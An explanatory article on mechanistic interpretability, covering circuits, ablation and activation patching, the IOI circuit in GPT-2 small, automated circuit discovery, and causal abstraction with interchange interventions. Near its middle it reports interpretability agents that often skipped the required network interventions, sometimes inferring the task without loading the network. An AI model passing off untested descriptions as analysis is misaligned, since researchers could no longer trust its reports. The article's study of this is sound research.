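# Relating learned neural-network circuits to higher-level descriptions of what they compute

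## What are a circuit and a higher-level description, and what has to connect them?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that studies the internal computations of trained neural networks and tries to restate them as algorithms a person can follow. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it in nearly the same words and repeats a common comparison with reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. The comparison fits because nobody programs a network's way of solving a task. Engineers choose a training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good enough, and the network's method is contained in those numbers. Much of the field's work is finding a small part of a network that produces one behaviour, called a circuit, and then matching it to a higher-level description, which is an account of which quantities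 the part computes, in what order, and which piece does what.

### The parts of a network

The smallest part is the neuron. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation. Weights stay fixed once training ends, but activations depend on the input.

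Today's language models are mostly transformers, networks that process text as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token the transformer keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's. MLP blocks (the letters stand for multi-layer perceptron) are layers of ordinary neurons that transform the information at each position separately. Every head and every block reads the stream, computes something, and adds its result back in. Leaving aside a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the outcome as a plain sum:

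stream after layer *L* = token embeddings + all attention outputs up to *L* + all MLP outputs up to *L*

The embeddings are the numbers that represent each token as it enters the network. Because everything else is a sum of separate terms, a researcher can remove or replace one head's term and then run the rest of the computation. Li and Subramani (2026) point out in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that the sum also lets a component's output affect any later component, not only those in the next layer. The whole computation therefore forms a graph whose nodes are the components and whose edges are the flow of information between them.

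A circuit is a subgraph of that graph whose components and connections together reproduce one narrow behaviour of the full network. The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". A circuit's measured size depends on what the researcher counts as a component. The models in Li and Subramani's study have between 234 and 1,188 components if one counts attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and between 229,376 and 350,208 if one counts single MLP neurons.

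### Function, algorithm and implementation

The usual way to separate questions about a computation comes from the computational neuroscientist David Marr, whose book *Vision* (1982) explains it with a supermarket cash register. The top level describes the register's function, which is addition. It assigns 7 to the pair 3 and 4, whether the numbers are written in Arabic or Roman numerals. This level also covers why addition is the right function for shopping. For example, the order in which goods reach the cashier should not change the bill. The algorithm is a way of writing numbers down plus a procedure for handling them, such as adding the last digits first and carrying. The implementation is the physical device. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register's wires and transistors.

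Marr's levels constrain each other only loosely. Several algorithms can usually compute the same function, and one algorithm can run on very different hardware. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) apply these levels to language models and place circuits at the implementation level. A researcher who has found a circuit therefore knows which parts of the network perform the computation, but may still not know which algorithm they carry out.

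The logical function XOR, or "exclusive or", shows the gap. It takes two inputs *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when exactly one of them is 1. One way to write it is (*a* OR *b*) AND NOT (*a* AND *b*). Another is (*a* AND NOT *b*) OR (*b* AND NOT *a*).

| *a* | *b* | *a* OR *b* | *a* AND *b* | *a* AND NOT *b* | *b* AND NOT *a* | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
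| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both formulas produce the last column, which is the function, but they use different middle columns. The first formula computes the third and fourth columns, which contain 1 and 0 for both (0, 1) and (1, 0), so after that step the two inputs can no longer be distinguished. The second formula keeps them distinct until the final OR. Because the formulas agree on all four possible inputs, an experiment that only supplies values of *a* and *b* and reads the answer cannot determine which formula is being used.

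Each formula can be implemented with two neurons. Network A has the neurons ReLU(*a* + *b*) and ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1), and its output is the first activation minus twice the second. Network B has the neurons ReLU(*a* − *b*) and ReLU(*b* − *a*), and its output is their sum. If any output above zero counts as a 1, both networks compute XOR, A by the first formula and B by the second.

### What a complete explanation contains

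We can always explain a network's output on a given input by recording every multiplication and addition that produced it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that such a record amounts to a proof that the network gives that output. For a language model, the record runs to billions of steps, and no one learns anything from reading it. A useful explanation has to leave out most of these steps, and it is difficult to do so while still describing the computation the network actually performs.

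In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) say that connecting a circuit to a higher-level description requires an algorithm, a location in the network where it runs, and a map that translates activations at that location into values of the algorithm's variables. For network A, the algorithm is the first XOR formula and the location is the pair of neurons. The map sets *a* OR *b* to 1 when the first neuron's activation is above zero, and *a* AND *b* to 1 when the second neuron's is. The map is needed even here because the first neuron's activation on the input (1, 1) is 2, a value that does not occur in the formula.

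The map also has to be consistent. Running the network for a step and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm for a step. On input (1, 1), network A's activations are 2 and 1. The map translates these to 1 and 1, and the formula then gives 1 AND NOT 1, which is 0. The network itself computes 2 − 2, which is also 0. The two results also match on the other three inputs.

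A variable need not correspond to a single neuron. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, construct a small network whose first layer contains the same two neurons as network B. They translate the pair into one variable, which is 1 if the two activations are equal, and that happens exactly when the inputs agree. One could also translate the neurons separately, as *a* AND NOT *b* and *b* AND NOT *a*. Both readings are accurate, so the choice of map partly determines which algorithm one finds. Philosophers faced this problem long before deep learning. Early accounts held that a physical system implements a computation if some mapping takes the system's states to the computation's states. Critics replied that, with enough freedom in choosing the mapping, almost any system implements almost any computation. Geiger and colleagues answer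 by requiring the map to preserve cause and effect as well, so that a change in the network has the same effect as the corresponding change in the algorithm.

### Ablation and activation patching

Testing that requirement means changing something in the network. The simplest experiment is ablation, which removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs, to see how the output changes. Setting network A's second neuron to zero leaves ReLU(*a* + *b*), so the network computes OR and is wrong only on (1, 1). This matches the first formula, which also reduces to OR when *a* AND *b* is fixed at 0. Setting network B's first neuron to zero produces an error on (1, 0) instead. Ablating one neuron in each network therefore distinguishes them, even though the intact networks behave identically.

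Ablation is a less precise test in a real model, because removing any large set of components does some harm. Li and Subramani therefore compare the loss of accuracy after removing a circuit with the loss after removing a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. On most of their six tasks, removing the circuit's heads and blocks reduced accuracy clearly more than removing the random set. On Boolean logic problems the difference was small even though the same components had recurred across examples, which shows that a component can appear regularly in the analysis of a task without mattering much to the answer.

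Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one it had on another input, rather than deleting it. For IOI the other input might be "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the drink to", where the right completion is "John". The researcher runs the model on both sentences, then runs it on the original again with one attention head's activation copied from the altered sentence. Barez and colleagues define the effect as *M*(normal run) − *M*(patched run), where *M* is a measure of performance such as the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". If *M* falls from 3 to 1, the effect is 2, and the head carries information that affects which name the model predicts. Zero ablation can put a component into a state it never otherwise enters. Patching avoids this because the component takes the patched value on some input.

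Researchers also use both experiments to test whole circuits. They patch everything outside the circuit and measure how closely the result matches the full model's behaviour, which is called the circuit's faithfulness. According to Barez and colleagues, circuits usually explain 60 to 80% of the variation in behaviour, so a typical circuit leaves 20 to 40% unexplained before anyone tries to interpret it.

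Researchers can look for an algorithm's intermediate values in a network's activations using probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some property from the activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Suppose network B had a third neuron computing ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1), with an outgoing weight of zero. A probe on that neuron would recover *a* AND *b* perfectly, and a researcher might conclude that the network follows the first formula, even though the neuron has no effect on the output. Probes can mislead in less artificial ways in large models. Later layers may never use information left over from an earlier step, a probe may detect something that merely correlates with the property, and a powerful enough probe can compute the property itself. Intervening on the activations gives better evidence of what the network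 uses. But if erasing a piece of information changes nothing, the network may not use it, or may hold a second copy elsewhere.

### Circuit first or algorithm first

Nobody can search through every algorithm and every part of a large network at once, so researchers either choose a part of the network and look for the algorithm it implements, or choose an algorithm and look for the part that implements it. Méloux and colleagues call these strategies "where-then-what" and "what-then-where".

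Researchers who start with the circuit use ablation and patching to find the components that matter for a behaviour, then ask what each one does. Wang and colleagues found their circuit for IOI this way in 2022. Researchers don't have to guess the algorithm beforehand, but they still have to interpret the resulting diagram of connected parts, and much of that interpretation depends on human judgement.

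Algorithm-first work begins with a hypothesis about what the network computes. In one task from *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a language model has to say whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The proposed algorithm compares the price with each bound and answers yes if both conditions hold. The researcher then searches the activations for places that behave like the results of those comparisons, and tests each candidate by making matching patches in the network and the algorithm and comparing their outputs (an interchange intervention). This test is sharper, but it covers only algorithms somebody has thought of, and there is no systematic way to list the possibilities. Neither strategy guarantees a single answer. In one small network trained on XOR, Méloux and colleagues counted tens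 of thousands of explanations that passed the tests, most of them incompatible with each other.

### Why the match matters

For XOR, it arguably matters little which formula a network follows, because both give the right output for all four inputs. Knowing the formula only helps to predict what happens when someone damages the network. But most tasks have far more inputs than anyone can try, so two algorithms may agree on every case in the test set and differ outside it. Marr remarked that different algorithms "tend to fail in radically different ways" when pushed to their limits.

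In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) deliberately produced such a case. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. The training strings couldn't distinguish between two rules, one requiring equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and the other requiring the brackets to nest properly. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on strings of this kind. The researchers then tested them on strings like "())(", which have equal numbers of each bracket but don't nest properly. Some models accepted these strings, some rejected them, and a small group used only the first bracket to decide. The researchers could largely predict which models would apply the nesting rule by looking for attention heads that, on strings like those used in training, tracked where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones up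 to that point.

Ablation showed that some of those heads worked against the nesting rule that their presence predicted. So a feature can predict behaviour without being part of the mechanism that produces it, which raises a doubt about the case for causal testing. Huang and colleagues have evidence in favour of causal testing. Across five tasks, they tried to predict whether a language model would answer correctly on unfamiliar inputs, such as price questions in lira instead of dollars. Checking whether the model had computed the algorithm's key intermediate values improved on earlier methods by 13.84% on average, on a standard measure of how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones.

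The two results are easier to reconcile than they look. Li and colleagues could compare hundreds of models trained on the same task to find what their attention patterns correlated with. Someone studying a single large language model has no such population to compare it with, and has more reason to ask which of its parts produce the answer.

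## How do researchers go from a circuit to a description of its algorithm?

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard procedure for the circuit-first route. Earlier studies had followed this procedure informally. Researchers choose a behaviour, prompts that produce it, contrasting prompts that don't, and a metric to measure it. They then decide what to count as a component, use many rounds of activation patching to remove whatever the behaviour doesn't depend on, and interpret what is left.

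The contrasting prompts limit what the experiment can find. In one of Conmy and colleagues' examples, the model has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a two-digit number above 17. In the contrasting prompts the first year ends in 01, so almost any ending is acceptable. Patching between the two removes the information about 17 but keeps everything the prompts share, including the fact that a number should come next. A component that supplies only shared information won't show up in the circuit, even if the model needs it to finish the sentence.

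Patching can also work in two directions, as Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Copying a contrasting activation into the normal run tests whether a component is necessary for the behaviour, while copying a normal activation into the contrasting run tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it.

### The circuit for indirect object identification

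Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked through the whole procedure for IOI in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. They measured the behaviour by the logit difference, which is the right name's score minus the wrong name's. Over 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, and the right name scored higher in 99.3% of them. Their contrasting sentences had the same grammar but three different names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave the drink to", so neither Alice nor Tom is the better answer. To ablate a component, they replaced its activation with its average over such sentences.

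An attention head forms a query at its own position, compares it with a key at each position so far, and brings in content (the value) from the positions that match best. One head can therefore influence another through the second head's queries, keys or values. Ordinary patching mixes all these routes together. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate them:

1. Run the model on the original and the contrasting sentence, and store all activations.
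2. Run the original again with the sending head at its contrasting value and all other heads held at their original values. Record what reaches the chosen receiver.
3. Run the original once more, give the receiver that recorded input, let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

The researchers started at the output and worked backwards. They patched the direct path from each head to the output and found three heads in layers 9 and 10 that push the output strongly towards the right name. These heads, which they called name movers, attend mostly to "Mary" and copy what they attend to. When the researchers passed a name through one of these heads' weights, the name was among the five top-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

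To learn why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John", Wang and colleagues patched the paths into their queries and found four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John). Patching those four made the name movers attend more to the first "John". Tracing back another step, they found heads that detect the repetition of "John". The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

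| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends to | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | the token after the first "John" | the first "John" | which token came just before |
| Duplicate token | 3 | the second "John" | the first "John" | where the name occurred before |
| Induction | 4 | the second "John" | the token after the first "John" | the same signal, by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | the final "to" | the second "John" | a signal to avoid "John" |
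| Name mover | 3 | the final "to" | "Mary" | "Mary", raising its score |
| Negative name mover | 2 | the final "to" | "Mary" | the opposite, lowering its score |
| Backup name mover | 8 | the final "to" | names, in varying ways | little, unless the name movers fail |

Wang and colleagues summarize the circuit as a three-step algorithm: identify all the names so far, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the remaining name. The steps correspond, in order, to duplicate token heads, S-inhibition heads and name movers.

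The algorithm simplifies the circuit. For example, no group of heads produces a list of names. The S-inhibition heads carry two separate signals, one for the name "John" and one for the position where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues patched in these signals from altered sentences and found that the logit difference is roughly 2.31*p* + 0.99*t*. Here *p* is 1 if the position signal is intact and −1 if it is reversed, while *t* is 1 if the name signal is intact, 0 if it concerns an unrelated name and −1 if it is reversed. So the model relies more on avoiding a position than on avoiding a name, a difference that the second step of the algorithm leaves out.

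The description does yield a correct prediction. If the model finds the answer by detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before John's gift, and the model chose the wrong name 23.4% of the time instead of 0.7%. An extra mention of John had no such effect (0.4%). The researchers concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

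### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues also proposed three numerical tests of the circuit itself. One of them, faithfulness, requires |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| to be small, where *F*(*M*) is the full model's average logit difference and *F*(*C*) is the circuit's, with everything outside the circuit ablated. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.

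Testing a circuit's faithfulness doesn't reveal whether a duplicate has been left out. Suppose a model runs two identical circuits side by side and answers if either one does. Each circuit alone is perfectly faithful, but describing only one leaves out half of the mechanism. When Wang and colleagues dropped the backup and negative name movers and a few weaker heads from their circuit, the gap between the circuit's performance and the full model's shrank to 0.1, so the less complete circuit scored better on faithfulness.

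Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to behave similarly when the same components are removed from both. That is, |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)| should be small for every set *K* of the circuit's components. With 26 heads there are about 67 million such sets, so the researchers tried only some. Removing random sets, or one whole class at a time, produced small gaps for the full circuit and large ones for the reduced circuit. But when they searched for sets that would widen the gap, it reached as much as 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. They usually could not interpret the sets they found this way.

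A circuit is minimal if every component is needed. A component counts as needed if there is some set *K* of other components such that removing it after removing *K* makes a clear difference. All the heads passed this test, though removing some of them changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

So the circuit passes the test for superfluous parts but fails the strictest test for missing ones. It also leaves out the MLP blocks, which Wang and colleagues never patched. Ablating any single block after the first had little effect on performance, but ablating all of them together made the model unable to do the task. The three steps describe how attention heads move names, but they don't explain what the rest of the model contributes.

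### Automating the search

Tracing 26 heads by hand took a research team many separate experiments. Conmy and colleagues automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). It starts from the complete graph *G* and goes through the components from output to input. At each one it tries replacing every incoming connection with its value on the contrasting prompt. Let *D* be the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. ACDC deletes the connection for good if

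*D*(*G*, current graph without the connection) − *D*(*G*, current graph) < τ

where the researcher sets the threshold τ. On the task of completing years, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 connections, and human analysts had already identified all 68. It did less well on IOI's negative name movers. These heads lower the score for the right answer, so an algorithm that tries to preserve that score has no reason to keep them. Using KL divergence as the measure recovered them only when the threshold was very low.

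ACDC runs the model separately for each connection it tests, which becomes too slow for large models. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all connections at once from gradients, which measure how the model's error (its loss) responds to a small change in a connection's value. If a connection carries *z* on the normal prompt and *z*′ on the contrasting one, its estimated effect is (*z*′ − *z*) times the gradient at *z*. EAP needs only two forward runs and one backward run for the whole network.

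The estimate fails where the slope is zero. Suppose *z* is 0, *z*′ is 4, and the loss depends on the connection as ReLU(*z* − 2). Patching would raise the loss from 0 to 2, but the slope at 0 is zero, so EAP gives the connection a score of zero. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) corrects this with EAP-IG, which uses integrated gradients to average the slope at several points between the two inputs. With the paper's usual five points, the connection would carry 0, 0.8, 1.6, 2.4 and 3.2. The slopes there are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.4, so the score is 4 × 0.4 = 1.6, close to the true effect of 2.

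The researcher then keeps the highest-scoring connections. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), for instance, a circuit is the smallest set of these connections that achieves at least 80% of the model's performance. Hanna and colleagues tested EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small and found its circuits at least as faithful as EAP's. Circuits from both methods overlapped heavily with those that researchers had found by patching, so overlap with a known circuit is poor evidence that a new one is faithful.

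By 2025 these methods had little room left to improve on the easy tests. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, compared methods on *MIB* (2025), a public benchmark, using a score that is 0 when circuits of every size behave exactly like the full model. For IOI in GPT-2 small, random circuits scored 0.75, EAP and EAP-IG 0.03, and the best new entries 0.02. On difficult school science questions in the much larger Llama 3.1 8B, EAP scored 0.18 and two versions of EAP-IG scored 0.22 and 0.37, so EAP-IG's correction for flat slopes evidently doesn't always help.

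The software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) still recommends EAP-IG as the default, but a comparison from October 2026 gives some reason to doubt that choice. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) ranked attention heads by several methods on five tasks in three models. Besides faithfulness, they measured how much removing the circuit hurt performance on the task, and how much of that harm was specific to it. Higher is better in every column.

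| Method | Harm to the task | Faithfulness | Harm to the task minus harm to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner (learns which sets of heads matter together) | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching, one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka Attribution (learns which heads suffice) | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

JuntaLearner, Vaidyanathan and colleagues' own method, patches heads in groups because a backup component can hide the importance of a head patched alone. On average it performs only slightly better than exact patching, but on Llama 3.1 8B it took about 15 minutes, compared with 97 for exact patching.

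The ranking can reverse depending on the metric. On *MIB*'s tasks, Matryoshka Attribution's circuits often outperformed the full model. They rank ahead of JuntaLearner's on a score that rewards performance, but far behind on one that penalises any departure from the model. The second score is the relevant one for describing what the model does, since a circuit that outperforms the model has probably left out something that lowers the model's performance.

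### How hard the search is

None of these methods guarantees the smallest circuit, because the search is computationally hard. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham showed in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025) that, for multi-layer perceptrons, finding the smallest circuit that reproduces a network's output on even one input is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. Requiring the circuit to work on all inputs makes the problem harder. Many versions remain intractable even when features of the network or circuit are kept small, or when an approximate answer is enough.

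These are worst-case results, and trained networks may be easier. Adolfi and colleagues also found more modest goals that an algorithm can reach quickly, such as finding a working circuit with at least one necessary part. This is closer to what researchers obtain in practice. A published circuit works, but a smaller or quite different one may work too.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, suggest avoiding the search in large models by checking whether a small model solves the task in the same way and, if it does, interpreting only the small one. To check, they compare the models' internal activations, without first working out either algorithm.

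### Units that are easier to read

Even a small circuit can be uninterpretable if its individual units are. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe the main difficulty, polysemanticity: one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in activation space that each represent one concept.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic built circuits from such features in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They trained a substitute for the model's MLP blocks, made of features that are mostly inactive at any one time. For a given prompt, they held the attention patterns fixed and added an error term to correct the substitute's mistakes. One feature's direct effect on another is then the product of an activation and a weight. The resulting attribution graph shows which features contributed to which others, and to the output.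 When the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated features for Texas, which promoted the output "Austin".

Many nodes in the graph already have a recognisable meaning, and the researcher needs no contrasting prompt. But the graph covers a single prompt and describes a substitute for the model, with error terms for whatever the substitute fails to reproduce. People still group and name the features. In a companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues wrote that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Because the method fixes the attention patterns, it misses an important part of a task like IOI, where the S-inhibition heads work by changing what the name movers attend to. Anthropic researchers later extended the method to explain attention as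 well.

In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI changed the network instead. They trained small transformers on computer code while forcing almost all the weights to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections. For tasks such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models of equal quality, and the researchers could follow some of them connection by connection. However, such models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than ordinary ones of similar ability. They also have to be trained specially, and the researchers had only preliminary results on using their circuits to explain existing models.

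Ordinary neurons may be better units for circuits than researchers often assume. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that circuits made of neurons can also be small, and it replaces integrated gradients with a different attribution rule.

### Assigning the roles

ACDC and attribution patching return a list of components and connections, perhaps with scores, but not an algorithm. The list wouldn't show that one head detects repetition and another copies names. Wang and colleagues learned what these heads do from further experiments, such as checking what they attend to in random text. Conmy and colleagues left this interpretive step to people, and Sun and Toneva write that it still usually takes significant manual effort.

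In 2026 researchers began using language models to work out what circuits compute. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of six published circuits. For each component, the agent proposed hypotheses, ran patching and other experiments, and wrote a description. Its descriptions often matched the published ones, though rarely all of them did. However, the same model could list the heads of the IOI circuit and their roles from memory, so a match may show recall rather than analysis.

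The published labels are also imperfect. Haklay and colleagues re-examined a head in another model that earlier researchers had labelled a "previous token" head, and found that it attended most strongly to the previous token in only 42% of cases. They propose a check that doesn't rely on published labels. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. In the IOI circuit, swapping two name movers changed the output less than swapping a name mover with a head of another class.

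Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoided the memory problem by using 84 small circuits built to follow known programs. The best agents chose the correct label from five broad roles for 79% of components and correctly described 83% of the tasks. Their detailed descriptions of individual components were weaker, scoring at most 0.59 out of 1.

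The agents' hypotheses usually fitted what they had observed, and most problems arose when the agents tested them. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest experiments, but only 52% of its code runs succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran code reliably but planned weaker tests. Coding errors should become rarer as models improve, but an agent that skips the test is more worrying. When Khan and colleagues let the coding agent Claude Code work without a prescribed procedure, it intervened on the network in only 15 of 31 cases. In four others it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network.

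The same weakness appeared in descriptions of a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama 3 8B, a naturally trained model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described eight of the ten components correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro got seven wrong, often because it mistook a component whose activation only correlated with the answer for one that helped produce it.

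## How is a proposed algorithm tested against a network?

A description of a circuit is a hypothesis until it is tested, whether a person or a language model wrote it. To test it, researchers need a version precise enough to predict what the network will do when they change something inside it. The usual standard is causal abstraction, which requires that matching changes to the network and the algorithm have the same effect. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives definitions of this kind for causal models in general. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applies the idea to networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

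### Two causal models and a map

A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a rule, called a mechanism, for calculating each variable from the others. For example, an algorithm that adds three numbers in two steps has inputs *x*, *y* and *z*, an intermediate variable *S* = *x* + *y*, and an output *S* + *z*. A network is also a causal model, with activations as its variables and mechanisms given by its weights and activation functions. Researchers can measure and set each of these variables exactly. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this advantage with the study of weather, brains and economies.

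An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a fixed value. If we set *S* to 9 while the input is (1, 2, 3), the output becomes 12, even though *x* and *y* are still 1 and 2.

The map between the two models is called the alignment map. In the standard definition, it gives each variable of the algorithm its own group of neurons and ignores neurons that belong to no group. The algorithm is then a constructive abstraction of the network if, for every intervention *i* that the map can translate,

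τ(network after *i*) = algorithm after ω(*i*)

Here τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates the intervention. Intervening on the network and then translating its activations must give the same result as translating the intervention and then carrying it out on the algorithm. The XOR map had to meet this condition only when the network ran without interventions.

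Beckers and Halpern also defined weaker relations, but they called this one the cleanest and arguably the easiest to use. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) still describes it as perhaps the paradigmatic notion and particularly useful for AI models. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that any such alignment breaks down into three operations, which together account for everything the algorithm leaves out about the network: dropping some variables, merging groups of variables into single ones, and merging several values of a variable into one.

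### Interchange interventions

A researcher who wants to apply the definition by setting *S* to 9 inside a network doesn't know which activations stand for 9. An interchange intervention solves this problem by using the activations the network produces on a second input for which *S* is 9.

Suppose two small networks both add three numbers correctly. Network C has one neuron that computes *x* + *y* and another that passes on *z*. Network D has one neuron that passes on *x* and another that computes *y* + *z*. In each network the output is the sum of the two neurons. The hypothesis is that the first neuron holds *S*. To test it with (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 6) as the source:

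1. Run the algorithm and the network on the source. The algorithm's *S* is 4 + 5 = 9. The first neuron's activation is 9 in network C and 4 in network D.
2. Run both on the base, but hold *S* and the first neuron at their values from the source.
3. Compare the outputs.

The algorithm now gives 9 + 3 = 12, so the network must also output 12 to pass. This isn't the right answer for either input, since the base adds up to 6 and the source to 15. Network C outputs 9 + 3 = 12 and passes, while Network D outputs 4 + 5 = 9 and fails.

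A single pass means little. Network D would have passed if the source had been (4, 2, 6), because the hypothesis goes wrong only when the two inputs differ in *y*. Researchers therefore try many pairs and report the interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = interchange interventions with matching outputs ÷ interchange interventions tried

If the inputs are random digits from 0 to 9, *y* is the same in one pair out of ten. Network D then has an IIA of 10%, although it adds perfectly. When the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing and IIA equals ordinary accuracy.

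If a task has only two possible answers, many outputs will match by chance or because the swap wouldn't have changed the answer. Geiger and colleagues (2021) therefore focused on pairs where the swap did change the output.

If a task is small enough, researchers can test every possible intervention. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues built a network by hand for a task called hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true and (A, B, C, C) is false. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. With three possible objects in four positions, there are 81 inputs. This allows 81² = 6,561 interchange interventions on each intermediate variable, and 81³ = 531,441 on both at once, with a separate source input for each variable. The network and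 the algorithm give the same output for all of them.

Erik Jenner and colleagues point out, in a comparison of testing methods on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI alignment research, that an algorithm can have an IIA of 100% without meeting the full definition of an abstraction. This is possible because IIA compares only final outputs. For example, a different algorithm for the addition task stores *x* and *y* separately and adds all three numbers at the end. It also predicts 12 in the example above, and network C matches it on every swap. But network C's first neuron has the same activation, 9, for 4 and 5 as for 3 and 6. No map can recover the separate values of *x* and *y* from that activation, so this algorithm is not an abstraction of the network.

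### Distributed alignment search

So far each variable has had its own neurons. Trained networks are rarely so tidy. Suppose network E has two neurons that both mix *S* with *z*:

*h*₁ = 0.8*S* − 0.6*z*, *h*₂ = 0.6*S* + 0.8*z*, output = 0.2*h*₁ + 1.4*h*₂

The output is *S* + *z*, so this network also adds correctly. The neurons have activations 0.6 and 4.2 on the base (1, 2, 3), and 3.6 and 10.2 on the source (4, 5, 6). Copying the first neuron from the source gives an output of 6.6, copying the second gives 14.4, and copying both gives 15. None of these is 12, so a researcher who tested only whole neurons would conclude that the network doesn't compute *S*.

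But we can describe the same two activations with rotated axes, *u* = 0.8*h*₁ + 0.6*h*₂ and *v* = −0.6*h*₁ + 0.8*h*₂. Then *u* equals *S* and *v* equals *z*. If we replace *u* = 3 with 9, keep *v* = 3, and rotate back, the neurons' activations become 5.4 and 7.8. The output is 1.08 + 10.92 = 12, as the algorithm requires.

In a real network nobody knows the right rotation. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes the weakness of the earlier method: researchers had to decide which alignments to test, and could miss structure that was there. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, replaced the guessing with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the rotation from examples:

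1. Choose a layer, and decide how many of the rotated coordinates to assign to each of the algorithm's variables. These coordinates form the variable's subspace.
2. Pick a base and one or more sources, and use the algorithm to work out the output after the interchange intervention. This is the training target.
3. Run the network on the same inputs. Rotate the layer's activations, copy each variable's coordinates from its source, rotate back, and finish the run.
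4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent so that the network's output moves closer to the target, then repeat with new inputs.

The network's own weights stay fixed throughout. Only the rotation changes, and a rotation can't create or destroy information.

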